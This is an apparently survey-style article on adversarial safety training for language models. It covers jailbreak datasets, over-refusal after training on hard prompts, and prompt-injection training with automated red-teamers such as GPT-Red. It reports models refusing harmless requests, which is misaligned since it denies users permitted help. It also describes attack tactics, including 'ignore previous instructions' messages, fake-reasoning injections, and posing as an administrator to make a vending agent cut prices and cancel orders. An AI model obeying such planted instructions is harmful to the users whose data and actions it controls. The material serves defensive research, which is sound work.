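| Embeddings only | 0% | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Rewordings only | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Both, separately | 2.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Both, stacked (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |

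Each percentage is based on 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. The paper's text gives MixAT's overall figure as 12.5%, one request fewer than in the table. The large differences are still clear, and some are surprising. Rewordings are the most natural-looking data in the table, but a model trained only on them still failed on more than half of the human-written jailbreaks. Training on perturbed embeddings, which don't correspond to any text, reduced those failures to zero. The model trained on rewordings also complied with 17.5% of plain requests, presumably because it had seen so few of them in training.

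Keeping the attacks up to date with the model being trained also mattered. When Dékány and colleagues generated every attack once, against the original model, the share of requests with at least one successful attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. Wallace and colleagues had found a smaller benefit from updating the model that their writers tried to fool.

Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11 in computing, compared with $192 for R2D2. Adding a small share of GCG strings to the mixture raised the cost to $80 and cut the overall failure rate to 7.5%. As with DAT, this resistance came with considerably more refusals of harmless requests.

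MixAT was much less effective against a new attack. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B trained with the version of MixAT that uses GCG strings failed on 15% of requests. Hu and colleagues later attacked the same released model. Inpainting succeeded on 77% of their requests, while none of their other attacks succeeded on more than 4%. KataGo similarly resisted the adversaries it had trained against but lost to newly trained ones.

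### Old skills in new combinations

Developers wouldn't have to wait for each new attack if they could predict it. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks are largely predictable because they mostly recombine skills used in earlier attacks. These skills might include adopting a persona or splitting a request into parts.

In one study, researchers collected 32 papers on jailbreak attacks published over two years and used an automated pipeline to extract the skills in each. They then compressed these into a small dictionary of basic skills and had language models describe every entry in plain words. Combinations of a few earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary grew.

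That improvement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an attack can use at most three skills from the dictionary, adding more skills to it can only improve the best match or leave it unchanged. A large enough dictionary might account for almost any prompt after the fact. A fair test in early 2024 would have been whether anyone could build the past-tense jailbreak from the skills known at the time.

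Dabas and colleagues tested the hypothesis more strictly by training models on varied combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. They report that the models resisted new attacks substantially better, including attacks spread over several turns, and refused few harmless requests. They also found that covering more skills mattered, not just adding more data. This may be because each new skill creates many new combinations. Thirty skills give 4,060 possible combinations of three, and a thirty-first adds 435 that more examples of the old combinations would not cover.

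Neuwinger and colleagues provide separate evidence that a model doesn't need to be trained on every variation. They removed the harmful details from 2,000 English requests to make templates, translated these into 44 languages, and filled them with many different harmful and harmless details. After training on this data, Olmo 3 7B's compliance with harmful requests from a different collection fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 15.9% to 2.0%. Compliance fell almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others.

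The training also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 83% to 76% for Olmo and from 84% to 69% for Llama. The comparison is with the same models before any of this training, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the varied prompts and how much from additional safety training in general.

### Realistic requests to coding assistants

In *ASTRA*, Xu, Shen and colleagues argue most directly for realism. They built an automated system to attack coding assistants for a 2025 competition run by Amazon. They consider an input realistic if it fits the assistant's intended job. This includes asking it to explain a common security flaw but excludes asking it to write fiction, even if the story conceals a harmful request.

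The system sorts coding requests by features such as the type of bug, the kind of program and the programming language features involved. It samples combinations of these and looks for boundary cases, where different safety checkers disagree. It then tests the target assistant on these cases and concentrates on the areas where the assistant fails. Finally, it trains the assistant on those failures.

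According to the paper's abstract, the resulting test cases make alignment training 17% more effective. No experiment in the paper produces that figure, and none compares realistic training prompts with the same number of unrealistic ones. The closest experiment takes a model trained to reason through written security policies and adds a more diverse set of coding tasks to its training data. With the larger training set, the model produced secure code more often, which Xu and colleagues themselves attribute to the set's diversity.

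They also argue that far-fetched attacks matter less because modern models can easily reject them. Their tests partly support this. An existing filter on the assistant's inputs and outputs blocked 88% of plain malicious requests but only 60% of those hidden in nested fictional scenes. A model that Xu and colleagues retrained did better, stopping more than 80% of jailbreaks on average. In any case, their definition of realism suits developers' everyday mistakes better than deliberate misuse, because an attacker has no reason to stick to the assistant's intended job.

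Wrong labels may limit this kind of training too. Xu and colleagues used a small judge model to check code for vulnerabilities. On code from the assistant trained to reason through policies, four out of five of the judge's alarms were false (20% precision). Such errors can displace real failures in the training data, as with the mislabelled inference examples in Stacey and colleagues' study.

### Natural or merely varied

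The best available test of natural-looking attacks compares MixAT's two simpler versions, one trained only on rewordings and the other only on perturbed embeddings. Dékány and colleagues ran this comparison on four models. The table shows success rates for PAIR, which generates natural-looking text, and for all attacks together.

| Model | PAIR, after rewordings | PAIR, after embeddings | At least one attack, after rewordings | At least one attack, after embeddings |
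|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 70% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50% | 72.5% | 85% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5% | 65% | 100% | 82.5% |

On three of the four models, training on natural-looking data gave better protection against natural-looking attacks. This is reasonable evidence for that limited claim, and it is consistent with R2D2's failure on requests phrased in the past tense. Against all attacks together, each type of training data did better on two models. MixAT, which combined the two types, cut the overall attack success rate to between 7.5% and 25%, so variety made a much larger difference than naturalness.

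Most of the other evidence also supports variety. DAT improved with more prompts per request, Dabas and colleagues found that covering more skills helped, and ASTRA's training gain came from a wider range of coding tasks. R2D2's failure on rewordings is harder to interpret because its training attacks were both unnatural and all of one type, and either could explain the failure.

A cleaner experiment would compare training on two sets of jailbreaks that were equally numerous, varied and effective against the starting model, but only one of which read like something a person would write. It would then test the resulting models on attacks by real users. As Kaur observed, no large public collection of such attacks exists, so the companies that run chatbots are in the best position to do the experiment.

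## Refusal of harmless requests after training on hard prompts

DAT, MixAT and training on past-tense refusals all made chat models refuse more harmless requests. This over-refusal resembles the accuracy that image classifiers lost on ordinary pictures, but its cause is easier to trace. Many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a frame, such as a role-play scene or a hypothetical question. If developers pair every framed prompt in the training data with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing all framed prompts, even when the request inside is harmless.

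The table shows how three rules that a model might learn would treat four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Refuse harm | Refuse frames | Refuse either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a frame | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless request, no frame | answers | answers | answers |
| Harmful request, no frame | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Harmless request in a frame | answers | refuses | refuses |

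Suppose a model is trained to refuse harmful requests placed in a frame, such as a role-play, and to answer ordinary harmless requests. Three rules fit this data equally well: refuse harmful requests, refuse framed requests, or refuse any request that is either harmful or framed. Adding direct harmful requests, which the model should also refuse, rules out the second rule but not the third. Only harmless requests in a frame, or harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, can distinguish the third rule from the first, which is the one developers want.

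### From single words to whole frames

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the earliest widely used test for over-refusal, focuses on words rather than frames. It contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2 70B, running with the instructions Meta originally supplied, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part. It also refused all the unsafe questions, though one only partly. A version of Mistral 7B without safety instructions answered nearly all the safe questions and most of the unsafe ones.

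Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were responding to words like "kill" rather than to the meaning of the whole question. They suspected that such words had rarely appeared in harmless contexts in Llama 2's safety training data, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published it. Training data can't have been the only cause, since removing Meta's system prompt lowered the rate of outright refusals to 14%.

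*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) later tested the effect of training data directly, using a public dataset called WildJailbreak. To build it, researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere collected jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots. They had language models combine these tactics to disguise harmful requests, and did the same with harmless ones. The dataset has 262,000 prompts with responses and covers all four kinds in the table above. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak.

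| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | Safe XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

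These results fit the three rules well. After training on disguised harmful requests alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes but still answered about a third of direct harmful requests. Adding direct harmful requests to the training data mostly stopped the model from answering them but didn't reduce over-refusal. The 300,000 general examples didn't prevent over-refusal either. Also adding harmless prompts, including look-alikes, cut refusals of look-alikes to 1.6%. However, the test look-alikes came from the same process as the training ones, so this figure may not hold for other kinds of frames.

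The harmless prompts also seem to have improved resistance to attacks from outside WildJailbreak. On a collection of jailbreak templates written by people, attack success was 36.7% after training on the two harmful kinds of prompt and 14.0% after training on all four kinds. A model that has to judge the request itself may depend less on the style of WildJailbreak's disguises. But the full mixture may simply have contained more safety data, which would also help.

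### Training on the hardest half

WildJailbreak's harmful prompts weren't selected for difficulty. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens when developers train on the prompts a model handles worst. They used two small chat models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and chose the prompts separately for each:

1. They sampled 64 answers from the model to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak.
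2. Three safety classifiers judged every answer. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of them agreed.
3. They kept the prompts that drew some harmful answers but not 64 out of 64. For the 8B model this left 2,388 prompts. Another 2,607 never drew a harmful answer, and five always did.
4. They ranked these prompts by their share of harmful answers and paired each with one of the model's own harmless answers, usually a refusal or a safe reply.

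They then trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of the prompts, a second on a random half, and a third, as a control, on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They trained two more copies, one on the hardest half and one on the random half, each with an equal number of harmless look-alikes mixed in. These are the results for the 8B model.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
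|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest half removed about four fifths of the successful attacks, but the model then refused most harmless look-alikes and almost a third of plain harmless prompts. The changes were even larger in the 3B model, where the attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 1.1%, while refusals rose from 14.3% to 90.0% on look-alikes and from 5.1% to 55.1% on plain harmless prompts.

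The control run rules out fine-tuning itself as the main cause. It used the same training method, the same number of prompts, and answers from the same model, but refusals of harmless look-alikes rose by only 10 points, compared with 61 after training on the hardest half. Refusals of plain harmless prompts hardly changed.

The control can't show whether the frames mattered or whether training on any refusals would have had the same effect. The WildJailbreak results suggest that the frames mattered, because training on refusals of direct harmful requests left refusals of look-alikes at only 2.0%. But frames can't fully explain the refusals, since plain harmless prompts have no frame and the 8B model refused seven times as many of them as before. It had probably become more likely to refuse in general. The Llama 2 model in the WildJailbreak experiments may have avoided this because it saw so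 many ordinary conversations in training.

### The price of adding look-alikes

After training on the hardest half of the prompts, the 8B model refused 83.8% of harmless look-alike prompts. Adding look-alikes to the training data cut that to 49.0% but raised attack success from 2.1% to 5.1%. The model still refused more than twice as many look-alikes as it had before this training.

The remaining benefit was smaller on disguised harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a separate collection that Gupta and colleagues also used for testing. The original 8B model failed on 3.2% of these. Training on the hardest half cut the rate to 0.3%, but with look-alikes added it was 2.9%. Training on the random half with look-alikes raised it from the original 3.2% to 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed versions stayed well below the original models on all three of their safety tests, but the 8B results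 on this test don't support that. A control run of the same length raised the failure rate to 5.0%, so part of the hard prompts' benefit offset damage from fine-tuning. The 3B model kept more of its gain, failing on 1.8% of the prompts, compared with 6.5% originally.

### Does it help to pick the worst cases?

Without look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts had almost the same effect as training on a random half. Choosing extreme prompts therefore didn't cause the over-refusal, which appeared whenever the training data contained only disguised harmful requests. The two halves were also less different than they might sound, because a random half should contain about half of the hardest prompts, and a prompt could be in the hardest half even if it drew a harmful answer only six times out of 64.

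Choosing the hardest half over a random half mattered more once look-alikes were included. The model trained on the hardest half gave 28 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 disguised harmful prompts than the one trained on the random half, but it refused 190 more of every 1,000 harmless look-alikes. That is about seven extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented if the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and about 68 if look-alikes are ten times as common. A developer might accept that trade-off to prevent help with weapons, but not to prevent rude jokes.

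Training on the hardest half with look-alikes gave a somewhat better balance between successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests than splitting requests between two models trained on the random half would. If a developer sent 58% of requests to the model trained on the random half alone and the rest to the one trained on the random half with look-alikes, attack success would be 5.1%, the same as for the hardest half with look-alikes. But the pair would refuse about 58% of harmless look-alikes instead of 49%. For the 3B model, the same calculation gives refusal rates of 75% for the pair and 66% for the hardest half with look-alikes. The hard prompts therefore seem to contain useful extra information. Adjusting the share of look-alikes in the random version might close the gap, but Gupta and colleagues tried only one ratio.

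They suggest that the easier prompts in the random half taught the model to make finer distinctions. Another possibility is that the model already refused those prompts most of the time, so training on them pushed it less strongly towards refusal and the look-alikes could more easily counteract that push. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it reports only one training run for each condition. The order of the prompts may also have had an effect, since the hardest half was ordered from hardest to easiest while the random half was shuffled.

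### How close the harmless examples must be

General harmless data works poorly even in large amounts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the harmless parts of harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open it and retrieve documents legally.

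The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything. After training on harmful prompts paired with refusals, the model refused every one of the cleaned-up prompts. When general harmless examples were added to the training data, it refused 71% of them. It refused 45% of looser rewrites that left out several details of the original, so the more closely a request resembled the harmful training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

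Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned-up prompts as the harmless half of the training data.

| Harmless training data | Everyday requests refused | School maths problems refused | Difficult look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 cleaned-up prompts | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

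The 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than 22,000 general ones, but they also led to more harmful answers. Refusals remained well above their original level on everyday requests and difficult look-alikes, although Xue and colleagues write in the paper's text that the method brought them below it. The examples also had to be very close matches. When the researchers used rewrites that could drop one detail, refusals of everyday requests rose to 54.6%, almost as high as with the general data.

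This supports matching harmless examples to the particular attacks in a training set. It also makes the remedy laborious to maintain, because each new batch of attacks may need new look-alikes. But the size of the effect may be unusual, since the model had to learn refusal almost from scratch and refusals were identified by searching for stock phrases like "I cannot".

### The wording of the refusal

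Developers can also change the answers that a model trains on. Many safety datasets use refusals that open with a stock apology and then give reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated these parts. They trained four base models with no earlier chat training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

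| Refusals in the training data | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock apology, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Leaving out the apology nearly doubled the share of safe questions the model answered. It also raised the share of harmful requests answered from 2% to 6% on this test, but safety fell little or not at all on a second test of direct harmful requests and on four sets of jailbreaks.

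The polite opening, "Thank you for asking!", did almost as much damage as the apology, even though it has nothing to do with harm. A likely reason is that a fixed opening lets the model choose the type of answer from a few words in the prompt, before it has written anything about the request itself. Refusal reasons that name the requested action leave less room for this shortcut because they have to differ from one request to the next.

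To test whether the effect depended on particular words, Kim and Kim added the apology only to refusals of requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "money", the share of harmless questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 36%. When it was "shoot", the share for harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. The share for money questions also fell, to 42%, when the apology was attached to a different word, so the effect extended beyond the chosen word.

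Safe XSTest questions are short and have no role-play frame, so these results don't show that rewording refusals would help with harmless role-play. Rewording changes the answers in the training data, so it could be combined with look-alikes, which add prompts.

### Tests that leave out harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in attacks that disguise text with characters from other alphabets. These attacks usually include a template telling the model that the text is encoded. The study used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, and sent each in three forms: as plain text, in the template with ordinary characters, and in the template with the characters changed.

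| Form of the request | Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful / harmless | Qwen2.5 7B refuses harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 93% / 10% | 93% / 11% |
| Template, ordinary characters | 99% / 83% | 92% / 12% |
| Template, changed characters | 98% / 99% | 88% / 33% |

Under attack, Llama refused every request, harmful or harmless, while Qwen could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama therefore looks safer than Qwen if only harmful prompts are tested. Most of Llama's over-refusal came from the template alone, with no characters changed. This shows that a template can trigger over-refusal in a released model, but the experiment can't show which training data caused it.

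A test that uses only harmful prompts can also hide progress. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open model with published training stages, one of which used harmless examples chosen to reduce over-refusal. Between the first and last stages, its refusal rate fell from 79% to 48% on disguised harmless requests and from 99% to 94% on disguised harmful ones. Such a test would have shown only the second drop, which is small enough to be chance.

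Developers also need to test refusals on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful data the model trained on. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding problems but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. XSTest can also miss increases in refusals. In the WildJailbreak experiments, removing the harmless training data raised refusals of safe XSTest questions only from 8.8% to 10.0%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 1.6% to 54.4%.

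### How far this applies to frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and small amounts of safety training, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the largest current models. Gupta and colleagues' 8B model over-refused less after the remedy than their 3B model did, so larger models may make the distinction more easily. But size alone doesn't prevent the problem, since Llama 2 70B refused far more safe questions than a model a tenth of its size. The argument about the three rules doesn't depend on size either. If nothing in the training data distinguishes harm from a frame, a larger model still has to learn the distinction elsewhere, such as in its earlier training.

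System cards, the reports that companies publish with their models, suggest that over-refusal is now low in many areas but persists in a few. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Harmless cybersecurity requests are harder to distinguish from malicious ones because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The small models showed the same trade-off, but Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6 in too many ways to attribute the change to any particular training data.

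Classifiers outside the model can also block harmless requests. Claude Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity use, and Anthropic says it set a wide safety margin that will continue to block some harmless work. These classifiers make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. A company can change the margin without retraining the model, whereas a model that has learned to refuse requests framed in a certain way needs new training data or a different prompt.

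OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can also refuse a broader range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, harmful requests are more common in that group, so the model refuses fewer harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. But a researcher flagged by mistake would have more harmless requests refused.

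## Prompt-injection training with an automated red-teamer

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow untrusted instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants. In a direct injection, the user types these instructions, perhaps to make a company's chatbot reveal a password. In an indirect injection, a third party plants them in a web page, an email or a file. Agents, which are models that read email, browse the web or run code on someone's behalf, may encounter planted instructions while carrying out a harmless request, so learning to refuse harmful requests does little to protect them.

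OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text returned by tools last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as

$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response satisfies both}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

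where $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ is the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions allow and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set that satisfies the next instruction down. Suppose the system forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in French, and a web page tells the model to print the PIN. The first two instructions leave only French answers without the PIN. None of these satisfies the web page, so the model ignores it.

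Read literally, the rule would let a web page add any task that nobody had forbidden. The indirect-injection tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are stricter, because an attack in those tests is an attempt to make the agent do something outside the user's original request.

### An attacker that doesn't learn

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a fixed format. A second model, which had no safety guardrails, wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break its instructions, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. The attacker's parameters never changed.

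A short program graded each answer, and the tasks were deliberately easy. Otherwise the attacker could win by making a task too hard, for instance by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. The defender would then fail for reasons unrelated to whose instructions it followed.

The training also made the model more resistant to human attackers. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bonus for success, and let them adapt to its replies. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). The attacks were new, but the tasks were of the same types as in training, so the experiment did not test the model in new situations.

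The trained model was still vulnerable to a better attacker. When Guo and colleagues froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually.

### Training both sides

*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a system that trains the attacker and the defenders together. One round works like this:

1. OpenAI picks a task and one of several defender models. The task might be to answer a question using search results.
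2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for them.
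5. The defender reads the final attack in the course of its work and continues from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It used about as much computation for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks told the defender to ignore previous instructions. Later attacks imitated the defender's reasoning so well that the defender treated the planted text as its own.

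Human attackers use that tactic too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted people's attacks from a 2025 public competition into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts compared with about 3.2% overall.

GPT-Red also worked on a live system, a vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator, as a human fraudster might well do, and got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

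### Keeping the attacks realistic

OpenAI built most of the adversarial tasks from ordinary tasks it already used to train its models' abilities, so the defender meets attacks during browsing, email and coding work instead of in a separate collection of strange prompts. However, OpenAI chose the attacker's goals, which included leaking data, running untrusted code and deleting files. The mix of harms in training therefore reflects what the developers worried about, which may differ from what attackers most often attempt.

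The attacker could change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It could not change files that an outsider shouldn't control, such as the user's own instructions to the agent. If it replaced an image in a search result, the new image had to keep the facts needed for the original task. OpenAI sometimes also limited an attack's format or length.

GPT-Red's knowledge of the defender was much less realistic. It could query the defender repeatedly, sometimes saw a full record of the defender's actions, and often saw the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Someone planting text on a web page would rarely have any of this. The extra information makes the search more efficient, but it also lets the attacker find weaknesses that an outsider might never discover.

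Rejecting invalid attacks matters because the attacker could otherwise win by exploiting the grader. In one example from OpenAI, the system message forbade symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases might learn to avoid writing Chinese. Programs and language models checked attacks for validity during training, and OpenAI judged by inspection that the checks worked well.

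For jailbreaks, OpenAI added two filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. That should exclude gibberish like the GCG strings, although a real attacker could still use them if they work.

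The number of defenders affected the variety of attacks. In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders that were robust to different attacks encouraged the attacker to search for each one's particular weakness. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack against the other eight, the attacks often failed to transfer. This shows that the attacks varied, but some were probably model-specific rather than data-specific, in Hu and colleagues' terms.

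### How GPT-5.6 did

GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks alongside its other tasks. Earlier releases had already trained on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red, so comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 doesn't isolate the method's effect. GPT-5.1 had no such training, but comparing GPT-5.6 with it also measures the effect of every other improvement made in between.

OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set worked against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. Training on milder failures therefore taught the model something about worse ones. OpenAI didn't compare this with training on the stronger half, so the result doesn't show which half makes better training data.

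| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Who wrote them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half, held-out datasets and coding | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| New indirect injections | GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | People | None succeeded |

The last three rows include results for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives slightly lower indirect rates for the two smaller models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The held-out attacks look much harder to resist partly because OpenAI chose attacks that often succeeded. Grading errors also keep some of these scores below 100%.

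The 0.05% figure is successful attacks divided by queries to the defender. An attacker that fails 1,999 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.05%, so the figure doesn't mean that only one task in 2,000 can be broken. Other collections of attacks gave higher failure rates. Sol failed on 9% of an older set of known attacks on search and function calling, down from about 30% for GPT-5.4. On a collection of fake-reasoning attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

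Tests that use GPT-Red also rely on the same attacker that generated the training data. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognize patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, just as the injury filter may have learned its contractors' tricks. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. In Go, a defender that had resisted its old adversaries lost to newly trained ones. A stricter test would therefore use a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6.

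### Attacks that people wrote

Of these tests, the replayed competition attacks are the most informative about realistic failures. People wrote them to win money and placed them where an outsider could plausibly add text. Because the attacks were people's own ideas, GPT-5.6 couldn't have resisted them just by recognizing GPT-Red's style. Its one apparent failure was a grading mistake.

In the competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

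An attack success rate averaged over attempts can still make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, 0.5%, but participants' attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before GPT-Red, failed on only 2.5% of them, while Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, failed on 53%. Many of the attacks had worked only on weak models, and none of those originally found against Qwen worked on Opus. Attacks originally found against Opus succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A strong new model will therefore do well on a fixed set of attacks if most of them were found against weaker models.

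Replaying old attacks has other limits. The people who wrote them couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tested only attacks on function calling, where a model calls outside software. The organizers had also given each participating company the attacks on its own models. OpenAI describes the attacks as held out, and the test's value depends on whether they were kept out of training.

Human attackers can also produce a skewed sample. One participant told the model it was in a simulation in 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The participants also seem to have missed many weaknesses. In OpenAI's copy of the competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to the announcement of *GPT-Red*. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-Red had more information than the participants did.

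### Harmless requests and ordinary skills

Refusal is a poor strategy for the defender because part of its reward is for completing the task, and an agent that won't open an email can't summarize it. OpenAI reports that it tested specifically for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for either.

Guo and colleagues give figures for the earlier method. Their training data included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password marked in the system message as not confidential.

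| Training tasks | Resistance to attacks | Score on over-refusal tests | Helpfulness in sensitive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

A higher over-refusal score means fewer mistaken refusals. Removing the look-alikes made the model slightly more resistant but much less helpful, which agrees with the WildJailbreak experiments. Training with the look-alikes hardly changed GPT-5-Mini's scores in science and maths, but its win rate in chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%. A measure of how much users like its style also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40.

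An agent could also become too suspicious of the text it reads. Some tasks require it to act on instructions from a file, such as when a user asks it to follow the set-up guide in a folder. If few training tasks were like this, the agent could earn nearly full reward by ignoring every instruction in a tool's output. A test that only counts refusals would miss the problem, because the agent would accept the request and then do it badly.

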